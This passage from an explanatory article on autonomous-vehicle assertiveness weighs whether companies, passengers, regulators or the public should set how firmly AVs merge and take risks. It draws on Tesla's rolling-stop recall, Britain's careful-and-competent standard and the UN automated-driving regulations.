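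The main objection to letting the company decide is that it has a financial interest in favoring its passengers, who pay for their trips, over pedestrians and other drivers, who don't. Geisslinger and colleagues cite research showing that passengers have a personal incentive to choose AVs that protect them regardless of the harm to others, which gives manufacturers a reason to build such cars. Waymo may have struck a good balance when it made its cars more assertive in 2025, but people at crossings had to adapt to a decision the company made internally.

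### Letting passengers choose

A passenger on her way to hospital might want a more assertive AV than a passenger enjoying the view. Geisslinger and colleagues consider user choice important, and decline to set the weights themselves, because priorities may differ between places and even between individuals.

Tesla already lets drivers choose the driving style of its Full Self-Driving system. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but a person must supervise it, so it is not an AV in the sense used here. In *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), one user said the aggressive setting seemed more human because people "roll through stop signs all the time". Another found the "Chill" setting "way too conservative".

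Tesla once programmed its cars to roll through some stop signs without fully stopping. Drivers had to select the "Assertive" profile rather than "Chill" or "Average", according to Motor Authority's *Tesla recalls almost 54,000 vehicles due to self-driving system*. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* lists the other conditions. The car had to be approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph (9 km/h), with good visibility and no speed limit above 30 mph on any of the roads. It also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby.

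If the sensors worked, the danger was small, because a car at that speed can stop in about 2 metres with half a second to react and braking of 4 m/s². The main risk was to anyone the car failed to detect, who had no say in which profile the driver chose.

After meeting with NHTSA in January 2022, Tesla agreed to recall 53,822 vehicles with software that could perform rolling stops. The company called the function a safety defect in *Important Safety Recall*, a letter to owners, and explained in *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* that an over-the-air update would remove it. The case suggests that a customer's choice doesn't make it acceptable to program a car to commit a traffic violation, even one that many people commit and that the software attempts only when the road looks empty.

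Yet drivers can still choose to speed. SlashGear's *Tesla's 'Mad Max Mode' Has The Government's Attention* reports that they can set the percentage by which the car may exceed the limit. In October 2025, Tesla added a "Mad Max" profile, advertised with "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes", according to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*. NHTSA asked for information and stressed that the human driver was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws.

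That month the agency had also opened an investigation into 2.9 million Teslas with the system. It was reviewing 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Claims Journal's *Agency Questions Tesla About ‘Mad Max’ Driver Assistance Mode* (2025). Those reports concern Full Self-Driving in general, so they don't show that the new profile was dangerous.

Regulators can't hold a driver responsible for speeding when a car has no driver. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis, an estimated 1,000 vehicles, exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The evidence so far is three links to videos, with no reported crashes. If the allegation is true, the agency can't hold the passengers responsible either.

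Letting passengers choose how assertively their cars drive can also make trips longer on average. Suppose an assertive profile saves its user 60 seconds per trip but delays other travellers by a total of 80 seconds. Passengers who consider only their own trips will choose it. If everybody does, the average trip takes 20 seconds longer than if nobody had used it.

A mixture of firm and gentle profiles could make exploiting AVs less attractive to human drivers. If just over a quarter of passengers chose a firm profile and the cars all looked alike, the chance of a standoff would pass the 25% threshold in the delay game, and drivers would have reason to wait for every AV. Passengers who chose a gentle profile would then benefit from other passengers' firm profiles. This would work only if the firm profile were safe, so someone other than the passenger would have to set its limits.

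### What regulators have decided

A regulator is accountable to pedestrians and other drivers as well as to passengers. It can also set the same limits for all companies, so that a careful company doesn't lose customers to a reckless one. But it has less information than the companies it regulates, and its rules take years to write.

Great Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law on 20 May 2024, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. The Act requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which ministers must consider when deciding whether to authorise a vehicle. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and British roads safer overall.

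The Law Commissions, the official bodies that review the law in England and Wales and in Scotland, had earlier put forward three possible standards, which the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) sets out:

- An AV could be as safe as a competent and careful driver.
- It could be as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through her own fault. An AV that held its right of way and was hit by someone pushing in might meet this standard, even if it could have avoided the crash.
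- It could be safer overall than the average driver. A company might then offset extra risk to pedestrians with lower risk to passengers.

The Department for Transport has proposed the careful and competent standard and ten accompanying principles. Under these principles, an AV should follow traffic laws and the Highway Code, behave predictably and interact safely with other road users. It should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group, which would limit how far a company could reduce pedestrians' safety to improve other people's. None of the principles specifies when an AV should insist on its turn.

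One respondent to an earlier call for evidence warned that a higher standard might make AVs so cautious that human drivers became more aggressive around them. The department gave other reasons for not choosing a higher standard: nobody had defined one, and it could delay AVs by adding to international requirements.

Officials plan to judge an AV by its behaviour. Two government agencies have adapted the framework that British driving examiners use, and the Dutch vehicle authority is considering comparing AVs with a driver good enough to train as an examiner. Judging AVs this way could discourage excessive caution, because the British driving test penalises undue hesitation as well as unsafe moves.

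The department decided against a numerical target, partly because the first fleets will be too small to show whether they meet one. At the human injury-crash rate implied by Waymo's American comparison, a company's cars would have to drive nearly 800,000 miles without such a crash before it could say with 95% confidence that they were safer.

The consultation on the draft principles closed on 9 September 2026. A pilot programme for self-driving vehicles had started in May, according to Future Transport News' *UK launches consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles*. But the government expects the full regulatory framework only by late 2027, Beyond the Vote (2026) reports.

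On 24 June 2026, the United Nations' vehicle-standards forum adopted Global Technical Regulation No. 26 on automated driving systems, according to Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith's *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. Each country that has signed the relevant agreement, including the United States, still decides whether to put the regulation into its own law.

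A parallel text, draft UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of those countries object.

The draft regulation also requires an AV to be at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. It addresses deference more directly than the British principles do, in a paragraph that prohibits unreasonable disruption of traffic. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) summarises a British proposal to clarify that an AV may still join a road from a slip road or wait to turn, even if others have to adjust their speed. On that reading, the AV at the roadworks may merge in its turn, even if the next driver has to slow down a little. Blocking the lane indefinitely might itself be unreasonable disruption,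 although a regulator would have to judge how long is too long.

According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the new rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on how a company manages safety, its documented case that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring once the vehicle is in use. Britain, in a further proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), wants manufacturers to explain how they apply the competent and careful standard, and would let them use different methods. The guidance is still a draft, and the forum expects to vote on it in March 2027. Each company would therefore decide how assertive its AV should be, and regulators would check its reasoning.

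The U.S. federal government has so far acted mainly after problems appear, through investigations and recalls such as those over rolling stops and school buses. In its January *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), NHTSA asked the public about the draft global regulation, including whether it conflicted with American safety standards and how it might affect innovation. Adopting the regulation would give the agency more to examine before cars reach the road, but the United States can decline if it notifies the UN forum in writing and explains why.

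States can act too, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways. The ban stopped a danger quickly, but closing one kind of road to a car is an imprecise way to adjust how firmly it merges.

### Asking the public

People who bear a risk have a good claim to help decide how large it should be. During their four-year review, the Law Commissions asked the public unusually concrete questions, including whether an AV should be allowed to edge through a group of pedestrians or break a traffic rule.

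As Millard-Ball argued, pedestrians can hold up an AV that always stops for them. If it edges through at walking pace, most people will step aside, but only because they might get hurt if they don't. This is hardest on people who can't see the car or can't move quickly. A better rule would let the AV creep forward to signal that it is waiting to go, as long as it can stop before touching anyone and does stop if someone stays put.

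People find questions about how a car should behave easier to answer than questions about probabilities. For the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, researchers held six workshops in three parts of the UK. Participants gave moderate support to the "careful and competent" standard and tended to describe it in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards or choosing a suitable speed. They were more accepting once they understood that it was higher than the standard of an average driver, so the way officials explain the standard can affect how people respond to it.

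In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents supported the standard and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a more ambitious standard, while others doubted that AVs could meet this one. Respondents weren't a random sample, so these figures don't measure public opinion.

Survey results can also be hard to turn into policy. The department cites a DG Cities study in which many respondents didn't regard safety as a priority, but which also found that a standard above "careful and competent" could significantly raise public support for AVs. Neither finding measures how many seconds of delay people would accept to prevent an injury.

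Most adults might also prefer faster traffic even if it made crossings more dangerous for children and people who walk slowly. Public views are a good guide to how an AV should behave towards others, but they therefore need a limit, such as the British principle against disproportionate risk to any group.

### What companies still decide

The law constrains some of these choices much more than others:

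| Choice | What regulators have settled or proposed | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a traffic rule to save time | Tesla had to remove rolling stops, and Britain's draft principles expect AVs to obey traffic law | Whether to make exceptions, such as crossing a double line to pass a stopped lorry, and risk enforcement |
| Taking its turn at a merge | The UN draft prohibits unreasonable disruption, and Britain's proposed guidance would allow moves that make others adjust their speed | How firmly to merge and how long to wait |
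| Accepting a chance of collision | AVs must match a careful and competent driver under the British and UN proposals | The highest risk it accepts for each manoeuvre, and how much delay justifies it |
| Dividing risk between people | Britain's draft opposes a disproportionate increase for any group | How much weight to give passengers, other drivers and pedestrians |
| Offering driving profiles | A customer's choice did not save Tesla's rolling stops | Which profiles to offer, and how much they differ |

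UN Regulation 157 is more specific about gaps and cut-ins, but it covers only automated lane keeping on certain roads. For most contested merges, no regulator has set how much risk of injuring others a company may take to save its passengers a given amount of time.

Regulators can hold companies accountable for how much risk their automated vehicles (AVs) take without setting the limit themselves. When a manufacturer explains how its AV matches a careful and competent driver, regulators could ask for the highest collision risk the AV accepts to save ten seconds, and how much of that risk falls on people outside it. They could also ask how often the AV makes other drivers brake hard or pedestrians step back, and require new figures whenever the company makes its cars more assertive.
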